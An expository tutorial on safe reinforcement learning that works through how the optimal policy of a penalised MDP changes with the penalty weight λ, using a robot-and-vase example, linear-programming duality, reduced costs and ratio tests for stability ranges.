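# How the optimal policy changes as the weight on a safety penalty varies

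## The penalty weight and a worked example

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. A reward written for the task alone often omits other things that matter. For example, a robot that earns points for reaching the kitchen loses none for breaking a vase on the way. A common remedy is to define a safety penalty that increases when the agent does something unwanted, and to train the agent on its reward minus the penalty times a weight, usually written λ (lambda). At λ = 0 the penalty has no effect, and at a very large λ it outweighs almost everything else, so the agent may do nothing. Between these extremes, the best behaviour stays the same over whole ranges of λ and switches abruptly at particular values, at least in problems with finitely many states and actions.

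### Rewards, penalties and policies

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π assigns each state an action or a probability distribution over actions.

Later rewards usually count for less, because a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ to the power t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a run never ends and favours reaching the goal sooner. With γ = 0.99, for example, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. A task with a known last step doesn't need discounting, so γ can be 1.

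Now add the penalty c(s, a), which is zero or positive. The total reward R(π) and the total penalty C(π) are the expected discounted sums that policy π collects from the start:

R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The penalised problem is to find the policy that maximises

R(π) − λ C(π), with λ ≥ 0.

C(π) is the unweighted penalty, and λ enters only in the last line. Because sums and expectations are linear, subtracting λC(π) at the end is equivalent to giving the agent a reward of r − λc at every step. So for any fixed λ, the penalised problem is an MDP with a different reward, and any standard learning algorithm applies to it. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) point to this convenience when explaining the method in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

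### Three kinds of penalty

The formula is indifferent to what c measures, and researchers have put quite different things there.

One such penalty measures side effects. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the general form as the specified reward minus λ times the deviation from a baseline, which is the state that some default behaviour (often doing nothing) would have produced. The best-known case is attainable utility preservation (AUP), from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), which penalizes changes in the agent's ability to pursue assorted other goals. The idea is that a broken vase gets in the way of every goal that involves vases, so a large change in that ability suggests a side effect, even if nobody listed vases as something to protect.

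To make this exact, the designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, numbered i = 1, 2 and so on. For each of them, Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted total of that auxiliary reward which the agent could collect by taking action a in state s and then pursuing auxiliary reward i as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for the action of doing nothing. Then

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

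SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

r_AUP(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

so that c is the ratio of PENALTY to SCALE, and doing nothing costs nothing. The bars in the first line mean that gains in ability count as well as losses. Turner and colleagues want this because of shutdown: an agent that disables its off-switch ends up with more ability than if it had let itself be switched off, and a penalty on losses alone would miss that. Their auxiliary rewards were random functions, 30 by default, though five turned out to be enough to discourage the side effect in one test. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review several rival measures, among them relative reachability, which counts only the states that have become harder to reach.

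Another kind of penalty is a running cost, which counts events such as collisions or speed-limit breaches. The designer usually has a budget d and wants the policy with the highest total reward among those with C(π) ≤ d, which is a constrained MDP. Lagrangian methods, which Spoor and colleagues study, turn this into a penalised problem by subtracting λ(C(π) − d) from the total reward. For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the budget can affect which policy is optimal only by guiding the choice of λ.

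The last kind of penalty applies when the agent enters a failure state, such as a robot falling over. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) subtracts a constant p from the reward on failure, which ends the run. Here p is the weight λ, and the total penalty it multiplies is γ to the power T if the agent fails at step T, and zero if it never fails. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses a harsher variant, which traps the agent in an unsafe state and penalizes it again at every later step. A toy chain of states in *ROSARL* (2023) shows how much the size of the penalty matters. With a penalty of 1 for the unsafe state, the optimal policy goes straight there, because doing so gets the agent out of another state where it would otherwise linger. Once the penalty exceeds 2, the optimal policy takes the other route.

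These differences affect what a large weight does. If only failure is penalized and the agent can avoid it altogether, a large penalty need not lower the agent's return. Massiani and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, some finite penalty is enough to make the optimal policy avoid failure, and a larger one does not make that policy worse. With a side-effect penalty, however, a large λ discourages the agent from doing the task, because nearly every useful action changes something.

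### The robot and the vase

A small example shows the essential behaviour. A robot starts in a hall, where it can stop or go. Stopping ends the run with reward 0 and penalty 0. Going has reward 0 and penalty 1 (for opening a door, say) and leads to a room with a vase in it and the goal on the far side. In the room, the robot can go through the vase, for reward 10 and penalty 5, or around it, for penalty 1. The detour takes time, so its reward is smaller, 6 in version A and 3 in version B. The versions are otherwise identical, and neither involves chance or discounting.

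Each of the two states has two actions, so there are four policies that fix one action per state. Under two of them, the agent stops in the hall and never reaches the room, so these two have the same totals and there are only three distinct outcomes.

| Policy | (reward, penalty) in A | (reward, penalty) in B | Score in A | Score in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| stop | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
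| around | (6, 2) | (3, 2) | 6 − 2λ | 3 − 2λ |
| through | (10, 6) | (10, 6) | 10 − 6λ | 10 − 6λ |

The score is R(π) − λC(π), and finding the optimal policy for a given λ means finding the largest entry in a column.

Take version A. Going through beats going around when 10 − 6λ > 6 − 2λ, which is to say when λ < 1. Going around beats stopping when 6 − 2λ > 0, or λ < 3. So the robot smashes the vase for weights below 1, takes the detour between 1 and 3, and stays in the hall above 3. The values 1 and 3 are breakpoints, weights at which the optimal policy changes and two policies tie. (Through also ties with stop, at λ = 5/3, but by then the detour scores 2⅔ and neither of them is optimal.)

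In version B, the optimal policy depends on whether going through beats stopping, which it does when 10 − 6λ > 0, or λ < 5/3. The detour beats stopping only when λ < 3/2, where going through is better still, and it beats going through only when λ > 7/4, where stopping is better. As λ rises past 5/3, the robot therefore switches from smashing the vase to not moving at all. No weight makes it take the detour, because choosing randomly between the other two policies, with suitable probabilities, would earn more for the same expected penalty.

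Discounting can move the breakpoints without changing the pattern. With γ = 0.9, rewards and penalties in the room shrink by a tenth, and in version A the upper breakpoint drops from 3 to about 2.84. The lower breakpoint stays at 1 because through and around differ only in what happens in the room, so discounting scales both sides of that comparison equally.

### The units of λ

λ is a rate of exchange, so many units of reward per unit of penalty. In version A, switching from through to around gives up 4 of reward and saves 4 of penalty, a price of 1 each. Switching from around to stop gives up 6 and saves 2, a price of 3 each. Those prices are the breakpoints.

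It follows that a weight means nothing until someone has fixed the scale of both quantities. Suppose a programmer decides to count reward in tenths of a point, so that every reward in the example grows tenfold. The breakpoints in version A move to 10 and 30. If λ stays at 2, a robot that used to go around the vase now goes through it, for a score of 100 − 12 = 88 against 60 − 4 = 56 for the detour. To get the old behaviour back the programmer has to multiply λ by ten as well. Turner and colleagues prove the general rule for AUP: replace the reward r by kr + b, with k positive, multiply λ by k, and the optimal policy stays as it was. (The constant b drops out because their result concerns discounted runs without end, in which every policy collects b at every step. In the vase example it would matter, since stopping ends the run one step early.)

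Dividing by SCALE in the AUP formula stops the units of the auxiliary rewards from affecting the penalty. If those rewards all double, PENALTY and SCALE both double and their ratio stays the same. But the right value of λ still depends on the units of the task reward. Turner and colleagues also remark that λ loosely expresses how badly the designer thinks the reward might be misspecified. This makes sense only if the reward has an agreed scale, such as 1 for finishing the task, because otherwise rescaling the reward requires a different λ even though the designer's beliefs haven't changed.

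Lindner and colleagues make the point about unit conversion for side-effect penalties in general. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, extend it to deep learning. They write that a coefficient "has no meaning on its own" and that a value that suits one task or architecture may fail on another. They prefer that designers state the constraint directly, because a limit on collisions is at least measured in collisions. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, take a more practical approach and build a correction for the relative scales of reward and cost into their method for adjusting λ during training.

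### What a designer would want to know

The most basic question is at which weights the behaviour changes. For the vase, this took a few lines of algebra because there were only three outcomes to compare. A grid of 100 cells with four moves in each has 4¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) policies that fix one action per cell. That is far too many to compare in pairs, so we have to use the structure of the problem to find these weights.

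How much the policy changes has little to do with how far λ moves. In version B, raising the weight from 1.66 to 1.67 takes the total reward from 10 to 0 and the total penalty from 6 to 0. The penalised score falls only from 0.04 to 0, so someone who watched just that score during tuning could not tell that the robot had stopped working.

The hardest question is whether anyone can choose a good weight before training. Sometimes a designer can at least calculate the weight above which the agent stops being useful. In the small grid worlds of Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal usually earns 1 and ends the run. After that the agent can collect no auxiliary reward, so PENALTY equals SCALE and the agent nets 1 − λ. Any weight above 1 therefore stops it from finishing. But this calculation doesn't show how high the weight must be to keep the agent safe. Turner and colleagues suggest starting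 with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does its job, but Lindner and colleagues, and Naiff and Goel, dispute that this is safe.

For larger problems, people usually choose the weight by trial and error. Ramirez and colleagues describe a network that had to have at least half its parameters at zero, where it took seven full training runs to find an acceptable coefficient by repeatedly halving the search interval. Fixed weights can also lead to costs well above or well below the limit. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares five fixed settings on a simulated drone task, with costs scaled so that the limit is 1. For one cost limit, the five costs were 18.18, 16.52, 2.47, 0.00 and 0.00, so three settings exceeded the limit and the other two used none of it.

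A range of weights found in one environment also doesn't carry over to the next. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests eight weights from 0.3 to 1000 in each of its environments. It sets each environment's upper bound at the largest weight up to which the agent keeps more than 75% of the return it earns with no penalty. In CarGoal, a driving task, none of the eight weights met this threshold, so the researchers used 0.3, which came closest.

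## The penalised problem as a linear program and its dual

Testing an agent at eight weights shows how it behaves at those weights but not between them. Linear programming can cover a whole range of weights because it describes all the policies of an MDP at once. For the grid of 100 cells, which has 10⁶⁰ policies, this description needs only 400 variables and 100 equations.

### Linear programs

In a linear program, we choose several numbers to maximise or minimise a weighted sum of them, subject to constraints that are linear equations or inequalities. The weighted sum is the objective, and a choice that satisfies all the constraints is feasible. The feasible choices typically fill a polygon when there are two numbers to choose, and a higher-dimensional solid with flat sides when there are more.

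If this shape is bounded, every point in it is a weighted average of its corners. The objective at that point is the same weighted average of the objective at the corners, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. So at least one corner is optimal. The simplex method, which George Dantzig developed in 1947, moves from one corner to a neighbouring one as long as the objective improves. Kallenberg's *Linear Programming and Finite Markovian Control Problems* (1983) sets out this theory before applying it to MDPs.

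An MDP can be written as a linear program if we describe a policy by how often it takes each action, instead of by the probability with which it chooses that action. In version A of the vase example, suppose the robot goes with probability p and, once in the room, smashes the vase with probability q. Its expected reward is p(6 + 4q), which isn't linear in the two probabilities because it contains the product pq. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, note that this nonlinearity is general and that a linear program still exists.

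### Occupancy measures and flow balance

The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state:

x(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

*The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes* (Post and Ye, 2012) describes x(s, a) as a flow. Mass begins on the starting states, moves as the policy directs, and shrinks by a fraction 1 − γ at every step, as if the run had that chance of ending. The total mass that passes through action a in state s is x(s, a).

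The total reward and total penalty are now plain weighted sums over all pairs of state and action:

R(π) = Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)

C(π) = Σ c(s, a) x(s, a)

The numbers x(s, a) have to balance, since any mass that passes through a state either started there or arrived from somewhere. Write μ(s) for the weight with which runs start in state s, and P(s | s′, a′) for the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. The penalised problem becomes

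maximise Σ [r(s, a) − λ c(s, a)] x(s, a)

subject to Σₐ x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every state s,

x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a,

where the sum after γ runs over all s′ and a′. This is the primal program. It has one variable per state-action pair and one equation per state. A penalty budget, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, would add just one linear inequality.

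Conversely, any x that satisfies the constraints comes from a policy. The probability of action a in state s is x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s. This ratio is 0/0 in a state that the agent never visits. Mifrani and Noll (2025), in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes*, allow any choice there because it doesn't affect the totals.

Version A has no discounting, but every run ends within two steps, so all the sums are finite and the same program works with γ = 1. Each action is available in only one state, so we can write x(go) for x(hall, go), and likewise for the others. All runs start in the hall. The program in full is

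maximise −λ x(go) + (6 − λ) x(around) + (10 − 5λ) x(through)

subject to x(stop) + x(go) = 1,

x(around) + x(through) = x(go),

x(stop), x(go), x(around), x(through) ≥ 0.

Stopping has reward 0 and penalty 0, so x(stop) drops out of the objective. In terms of the earlier probabilities, x(go) is p and x(through) is pq, so the troublesome product pq is now a single variable.

These variables date from 1960, when Alan Manne published *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions*, which used inventory control as its example. In a discussion paper, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models*, Manne gave each unknown two subscripts, one for the state and one for the decision, and interpreted it as their joint probability. D'Epenoux and De Ghellinck also published formulations in 1960. *Singularly perturbed linear programs and Markov decision processes* (Avrachenkov, Filar and colleagues,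 2016) reports that it took nearly two more decades for Hordijk and Kallenberg to find a single linear program for the general case of long-run average reward. Kallenberg claims that linear programming has the advantage of allowing sensitivity analysis, which shows how the optimal policy responds when the data change, as λ does in the penalised problem.

### Why corners are deterministic policies

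If the MDP has n states, the primal has n equations, and a corner can have at most n non-zero variables. With more than n, we could move a little either way along some direction and still satisfy the constraints, so the point would be in the middle of a feasible line segment and not at a corner.

Suppose every state has a positive starting weight. Then some mass passes through every state, so each state needs at least one action with x(s, a) > 0. A corner has at most n non-zero variables and there are n states, so each state has exactly one such action, which makes the policy deterministic. Post and Ye also prove the converse, so corners and deterministic policies match one to one. The variables allowed to be non-zero at a corner are its basis, which here means one action per state.

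When every run starts in the hall, the corners of the feasible set no longer match the deterministic policies one to one. In version A, x(go) and x(through) determine the other two variables, so we can draw the feasible set in the plane using those two as coordinates. It is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), which stand for stop, around and through. The two policies that stop in the hall share the corner (0, 0). If we also give the room a starting weight of 0.1, the triangle becomes a quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (0, 0.1), (1, 0) and (1, 1.1), one for each of the four deterministic policies.

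Any policy that is optimal with positive weight on every state is also optimal for a run that starts in the hall, because some policy is optimal from every state at once.

The match between corners and deterministic policies also holds without discounting. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves it for long-run averages, provided that every policy settles into a single recurring group of states. *On the Optimality of Pure Strategies*, a 1960 note published alongside Manne's article, used general properties of linear programs to prove that some optimal solution of Manne's program involves no randomisation.

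### The dual program

At λ = 2, the objective in version A is −2x(go) + 4x(around), because the coefficient of x(through) is 10 − 10 = 0. A short calculation shows that no policy can score more than 2. Multiply the hall equation, x(stop) + x(go) = 1, by 2. Multiply the room equation, −x(go) + x(around) + x(through) = 0, by 4. Adding them gives

2x(stop) − 2x(go) + 4x(around) + 4x(through) = 2.

Because each coefficient on the left is at least as large as the matching one in the objective, and no x is negative, the objective is at most 2. The detour scores 2, so it is optimal.

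The dual program is the search for the best such multipliers. Give each state s a multiplier y(s). The bound holds if, for every action, the combined coefficient is at least as large as the one in the objective, and the bound itself is Σ μ(s) y(s). We want the lowest bound, so the dual is

minimise Σ μ(s) y(s)

subject to y(s) ≥ r(s, a) − λ c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) y(s′) for every s and a,

where the sum after γ runs over the next state s′. Unlike the x's, the y's may be negative.

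The constraints are the Bellman inequalities. If y measures value, the right-hand side of each is the penalised reward for taking action a once, plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. By the Bellman equation, the optimal value of a state equals the largest of these right-hand sides over all actions. So the optimal values satisfy the inequalities, and Kallenberg shows that they are the smallest numbers that do, which is why the dual variables are state values.

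For version A, with y₁ for the hall and y₂ for the room, the dual is

minimise y₁

subject to y₁ ≥ 0 (stop),

y₁ ≥ y₂ − λ (go),

y₂ ≥ 6 − λ (around),

y₂ ≥ 10 − 5λ (through).

At λ = 2, the two room constraints are y₂ ≥ 4 and y₂ ≥ 0, so y₂ is at least 4. Then y₁ ≥ y₂ − 2 ≥ 2. The minimum is y₁ = 2, with y₂ = 4, and these are the multipliers that proved the bound. (With γ = 0.9, the go constraint would be y₁ ≥ 0.9y₂ − λ, and the room equation in the primal would have 0.9x(go) on the right.)

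### Strong duality and complementary slackness

The amount by which each Bellman inequality holds is its slack:

k(s, a) = y(s) − [r(s, a) − λ c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) y(s′)]

Multiplying each flow equation by y(s) and adding them up, as above, gives an identity for every x that satisfies the primal constraints and every y:

Σ μ(s) y(s) − Σ [r(s, a) − λ c(s, a)] x(s, a) = Σ k(s, a) x(s, a)

*Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) derives the same identity for problems with a fixed last step. The left side of the identity is the gap between the dual bound and the policy's score. If y satisfies the Bellman inequalities, no slack is negative, so the gap is not negative either.

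The gap closes when y is the optimal value and x comes from a policy that takes a best action in every state, since every action with x(s, a) > 0 then has zero slack. So the highest score and the lowest bound are equal, a fact known as strong duality. And because a sum of non-negative terms is zero only when each term is zero, feasible x and y are both optimal exactly when every action has x(s, a) = 0 or k(s, a) = 0. This condition is complementary slackness. For version A at λ = 2, it looks like this:

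| Action | Constraint | Slack at y₁ = 2, y₂ = 4 | x for the detour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| stop | y₁ ≥ 0 | 2 | 0 |
| go | y₁ ≥ y₂ − 2 | 0 | 1 |
| around | y₂ ≥ 4 | 0 | 1 |
| through | y₂ ≥ 0 | 4 | 0 |

In each row, the slack or the occupancy is zero.

The dual may not determine the value of a state that the optimal policy never reaches. At λ = 4, the robot stays in the hall and y₁ = 0, but any y₂ from 2 to 4 solves the dual, even though the room's true value is 2. Avrachenkov and colleagues put a positive weight on every state in the dual objective. With any such weight on the room, minimising would push y₂ down to 2.

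### Reduced costs are negative advantages

The slacks are also useful for policies that aren't optimal. Let V(s) be the penalised total that the current policy collects from state s onwards, and set y = V. Then k(s, a) is the loss from taking action a once in state s and following the current policy afterwards. In linear programming, this loss is the reduced cost of the action. In reinforcement learning, the value of doing this is written Q(s, a), and Q(s, a) − V(s) is called the advantage, so the reduced cost is minus the advantage. It is zero for the actions the policy takes, and if it is non-negative for all the others, the policy is optimal.

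Authors differ on the sign of the reduced cost. Kallenberg defines it as a loss, as here, while Post and Ye define it as a gain. *The Complexity of the Simplex Method* (2014) also defines it as a gain, so a corner is optimal there when no reduced cost is positive.

Suppose that at λ = 2 the robot goes through the vase. The room is then worth 0 to it and the hall −2. The reduced cost of going around the vase is 0 − 4 = −4, and that of stopping in the hall is −2 − 0 = −2, so either change would help. With Dantzig's rule, the simplex method makes the switch with the largest gain, which is to go around, and reaches the optimal policy in one step. Policy iteration, a standard dynamic programming method, instead changes the action in every state where a change would help, so the robot now stops in the hall and would go around the vase in the room. But the room is now worth 4, so going on to it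 from the hall is worth 2 more than stopping, and the next round switches the hall's action back. *On the Reduction of Total-Cost and Average-Cost MDPs to Discounted MDPs* (2015) explains that policy iteration is equivalent to a simplex method that exchanges several variables at once, with or without discounting.

Reduced costs describe a single deviation, but together with occupancies they give the exact loss from any other policy. With y = V, the identity above becomes

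score of π − score of π′ = Σ k(s, a) x′(s, a),

where k comes from π and x′ is the occupancy measure of π′. Post and Ye prove this as a basic property of the simplex method, and reinforcement learning researchers know it as the performance difference lemma. Take the detour at λ = 2, and compare it with a robot that stops half the time and otherwise goes through the vase. The loss is ½ × 2 + ½ × 4 = 3, so the second robot scores 2 − 3 = −1. Direct calculation agrees: half of 0 plus half of −2.

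### The optimal value as λ varies

The primal constraints contain only the starting weights, the discount factor and the transition probabilities. λ appears only in the objective, so changing it changes the direction of improvement but not the set of feasible policies. In the dual, λ appears only in the constraints. *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Xia and Ma, 2023) uses the same structure to trade average reward against its variance. The parameter they vary is a guess at the average reward. Apart from a term that is the same for every policy, this parameter also enters only the objective, and does so linearly. Xia and Ma use this to prove that the optimal policy stays fixed over intervals of the parameter.

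Each policy π has a fixed R(π) and C(π), so its score R(π) − λ C(π) is a straight line in λ with intercept R(π) and slope −C(π). The optimal value at any λ is the height of the highest line there, so the value curve is the upper envelope of all the lines. Randomised policies do not change the envelope. The occupancy measure of such a policy is a weighted average of corners, so its line is the same average of deterministic policies' lines and never rises above the highest of them.

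In version A, the envelope has three pieces:

| Range of λ | Optimal policy | Optimal value | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | through | 10 − 6λ | −6 |
| 1 to 3 | around | 6 − 2λ | −2 |
| 3 and above | stop | 0 | 0 |

The curve is convex, meaning it never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. At the weight halfway between two others, the height of each policy's line is the average of its heights at those two weights, and neither height exceeds the envelope at its weight. So the envelope at the halfway weight is at most the average of its values at the other two. In version A, the optimal value is 10 at λ = 0 and 2 at λ = 2, which average 6, and the value at λ = 1 is 4.

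The slope of the curve is minus the total penalty of the optimal policy. At λ = 2, the value is 2 and the slope is −2, so we can tell from the curve alone that the optimal policy has total penalty 2 and total reward 2 + 2 × 2 = 6. Because the curve is convex, its slope never decreases as λ grows, so the total penalty of the optimal policy never increases. The curve has a kink at λ = 1, where the slope jumps from −6 to −2, because the through and around policies tie there but have different total penalties.

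Convexity also limits the score of an agent that keeps its policy after the weight changes. As the weight varies, the agent's score follows a line that touches the curve of best possible scores at the old weight and never rises above it. For example, the detour policy would score −2 at λ = 4, where the best possible score is 0.

Most problems have too many policies to draw a line for each one. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) describes a two-step task in which one action leads at random to one of m states, each with two final actions. The probabilities are proportional to 1, 2, 4 and so on, so all 2ᵐ policies have different expected totals. With m = 20, there are more than a million policies, but the primal program has only 41 variables. It takes much less computation to solve the program at one weight and then check how far λ can move before a reduced cost,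 which is also a straight-line function of λ, becomes negative.

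## How far the weight can move before the optimal policy changes

Each reduced cost of a policy is linear in λ, so it changes sign at most once, at a value we can find with one division. The nearest sign changes below and above the current weight are the ends of the stability range, the interval of λ over which the same basis stays optimal.

### The ratio test

Take a policy π that fixes one action per state. Let V_R(s) be the total reward that π collects from state s onwards, and V_C(s) the total unweighted penalty. For an action a that π doesn't take in s, define

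ΔR(s, a) = V_R(s) − [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_R(s′)]

ΔC(s, a) = V_C(s) − [c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_C(s′)]

where both sums run over the next state s′. ΔR is the reward that the agent gives up by taking a once and then returning to π, and ΔC is the penalty that it saves. Either can be negative. The reduced cost is then

k(s, a) = ΔR(s, a) − λ ΔC(s, a),

and π is optimal from every state as long as k(s, a) ≥ 0 for all the actions it doesn't take. Where ΔC is positive, this means λ ≤ ΔR/ΔC. Where ΔC is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, so λ ≥ ΔR/ΔC. Where ΔC is zero, λ makes no difference and we only need ΔR ≥ 0. Provided that this last condition holds, the range runs

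from the largest ΔR/ΔC among actions with ΔC < 0 (or from 0, if that is larger or there are none)

to the smallest ΔR/ΔC among actions with ΔC > 0 (or to ∞, if there are none).

If the lower end is greater than the upper end, no weight makes π optimal from every state. Linear programmers call this calculation a ratio test, and Xia and Ma use a test of the same form to find the intervals for their mean-variance parameter.

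Each ratio measures reward per unit of penalty, the same units as λ. The upper end of the range is the smallest loss of reward per unit of penalty removed, among single changes of action that reduce the penalty. The lower end is the largest gain in reward per unit of penalty added, among single changes of action that increase it.

The computation takes two policy evaluations, one for reward and one for penalty. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2020), in *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, write the evaluation of a fixed policy as a single linear system, which here gives

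V_R = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r_π and V_C = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ c_π,

where I is the identity matrix, P_π holds the transition probabilities under π, and r_π and c_π list the rewards and penalties of the chosen actions. The matrix is the same in both, so we factorise it once, which takes on the order of n³ operations for n states if the matrix is dense. The second evaluation then costs only about n² more. After that, each ratio requires one pass over the states to which the action can lead. For the grid of 100 cells, this means two systems of 100 equations and at most 300 ratios, with no further optimisation.

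In version A of the vase example, suppose the robot goes through the vase. Switching to the detour has a price of 1, as before. Stopping in the hall gives up 10 of reward and saves 6 of penalty, a price of 5/3. The detour is cheaper, so the range ends at λ = 1, and going around is the action that takes over. The same arithmetic for the other bases gives:

| Basis in version A | Condition from the hall | Condition from the room | Stability range |
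| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| go, through | λ ≤ 5/3 | λ ≤ 1 | 0 to 1 |
| go, around | λ ≤ 3 | λ ≥ 1 | 1 to 3 |
| stop, around | λ ≥ 3 | λ ≥ 1 | 3 and above |
| stop, through | λ ≥ 5/3 | λ ≤ 1 | none |

The three ranges that exist meet end to end, so repeating the test at each breakpoint covers every weight.

### A penalty weight in an inventory problem

Tan and Hartman (2011), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Reward Parameters*, apply the test to a shop that decides each period how much stock to order. Customers want zero, one or two items with equal probability, and the shop can hold three. Placing an order costs an estimated $40. If the shop starts a period owing a customer an item, it pays a backlog penalty, estimated at $100. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to restock to three items whenever one or fewer are left.

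Here λ is the backlog penalty, and c = 1 for every period that starts with a backlog. The lower limit on λ comes from the option of ordering nothing when one item is left. Compared with restocking, this adds a one-in-three chance of starting the next period with a backlog, which costs 0.9 × $100 / 3 = $30 in expectation, but it otherwise saves $29.15. Restocking is therefore better by only 85 cents, in a state worth $858.50 to the shop. If the true penalty is below about $97, ordering nothing is better. There is no upper limit, because a higher penalty only strengthens the case for restocking.

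Tan and Hartman report these limits as percentages. The backlog penalty can fall by 3% before the policy changes, and the ordering cost can fall by 46% or rise by 4%. But each of these figures assumes that the other estimate is exactly right. If both may be wrong together, the policy is certain to stay optimal only while neither is off by more than about 2%. (Their printed formula for a single parameter has its two infinite cases the wrong way round, though their worked example treats them correctly.)

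The same would be true of several penalties with separate weights. Each action the policy doesn't choose adds one linear inequality, so the stability range becomes a region with flat sides. Tan and Hartman prove that this region is closed and convex. They also show that letting the parameters drift from one period to the next can't increase the error under which the policy stays optimal, and in some problems reduces it.

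### When the basis changes but the behaviour doesn't

In version B, where the detour earns only 3, the ratio test gives a breakpoint that nobody watching the robot would notice:

| Basis in version B | Condition from the hall | Condition from the room | Stability range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| go, through | λ ≤ 5/3 | λ ≤ 7/4 | 0 to 5/3 |
| stop, through | λ ≥ 5/3 | λ ≤ 7/4 | 5/3 to 7/4 |
| stop, around | λ ≥ 3/2 | λ ≥ 7/4 | 7/4 and above |
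| go, around | λ ≤ 3/2 | λ ≥ 7/4 | none |

At λ = 7/4, the best action in the room changes from "through" to "around". But every run starts in the hall, where the robot already stops, so it never enters the room. At λ = 1.7, the weight can therefore rise by any amount without changing what the robot does, though a designer who reads off the range for "stop, through" would conclude that it can rise by only 0.05.

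This happens because the corner for stopping is degenerate, meaning that a variable in the basis is zero there. In the basis "stop, through", x(through) is zero because no mass reaches the room. Several bases describe this same corner, each with its own range. Non-negative reduced costs guarantee that a corner is optimal, but a degenerate corner can also be optimal when some reduced cost of the current basis is negative. A correctly computed basis range can therefore end too early but never too late.

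A general-purpose solver might even return a basis that isn't a policy. In version B, the pair {stop, go} is a valid basis for the two equations, because the room equation forces x(go) to be zero when x(around) and x(through) are zero. This basis stays optimal for all λ of 5/3 and above, which is the full range over which the robot stays put. So two solvers given the same problem at λ = 1.7 could report very different upper limits without either having a bug.

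Skipping the states that the robot never visits doesn't fix this, because whether it's worth leaving the hall depends on the best thing to do in the room. For the basis "stop, around", dropping the condition from the room would give a range of 3/2 and above. That range includes λ = 1.6, where going through the vase scores 10 − 9.6 = 0.4 and beats stopping.

What works is to fix the occupancy measure and let the state values vary. Ghaffari Hadigheh and Terlaky (2004), in *Sensitivity analysis in linear optimization*, describe two small linear programs that do this, one for each end of the range. Applied to the penalised problem, they treat λ as an extra variable in the dual and find the smallest and largest λ for which some state values satisfy every Bellman inequality, with equality for each action that the agent actually takes. For stopping in version B, this requires

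y₁ = 0, y₂ ≤ λ, y₂ ≥ 3 − λ and y₂ ≥ 10 − 5λ.

A suitable y₂ exists whenever λ ≥ 3 − λ and λ ≥ 10 − 5λ, which is to say from 5/3 upwards.

The change at 7/4 may still matter to a designer. If someone carries the robot into the room, or it enters by mistake during training, it smashes the vase at λ = 1.7 and goes around it at λ = 1.8. Giving the room a small starting weight makes the objective include this case, and the value curve then has a kink at 7/4 as well as at 5/3. If every state has a positive starting weight, no variable in a policy's basis is zero, and the ratio test gives the full range of λ over which the policy stays optimal.

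### Three ranges that software can confuse

Ghaffari Hadigheh and Terlaky distinguish three questions about a changing parameter, and version B at λ = 1.7 shows how the answers differ:

| Range | What stays the same | Version B at λ = 1.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basis | the chosen action in every state, visited or not | 5/3 to 7/4 |
| Optimal solution | the occupancy measure | 5/3 and above |
| Linear piece | the slope of the value curve | 5/3 and above |

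When only the objective changes, as it does with λ, they prove that the solution range and the linear piece are the same interval unless the current weight is a breakpoint. At a breakpoint, the solution range depends on which of the tied solutions we start from. Version A has a breakpoint at λ = 1, where going through the vase and going around it are tied. Going through is optimal for λ from 0 to 1, and going around is optimal from 1 to 3. Tossing a coin to choose between them is optimal only at λ = 1.

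However, more than one behaviour can be optimal over the same linear piece. If the robot could pass the vase on the left or right for the same reward and penalty, both routes would be optimal over the whole piece, and a solver could return either.

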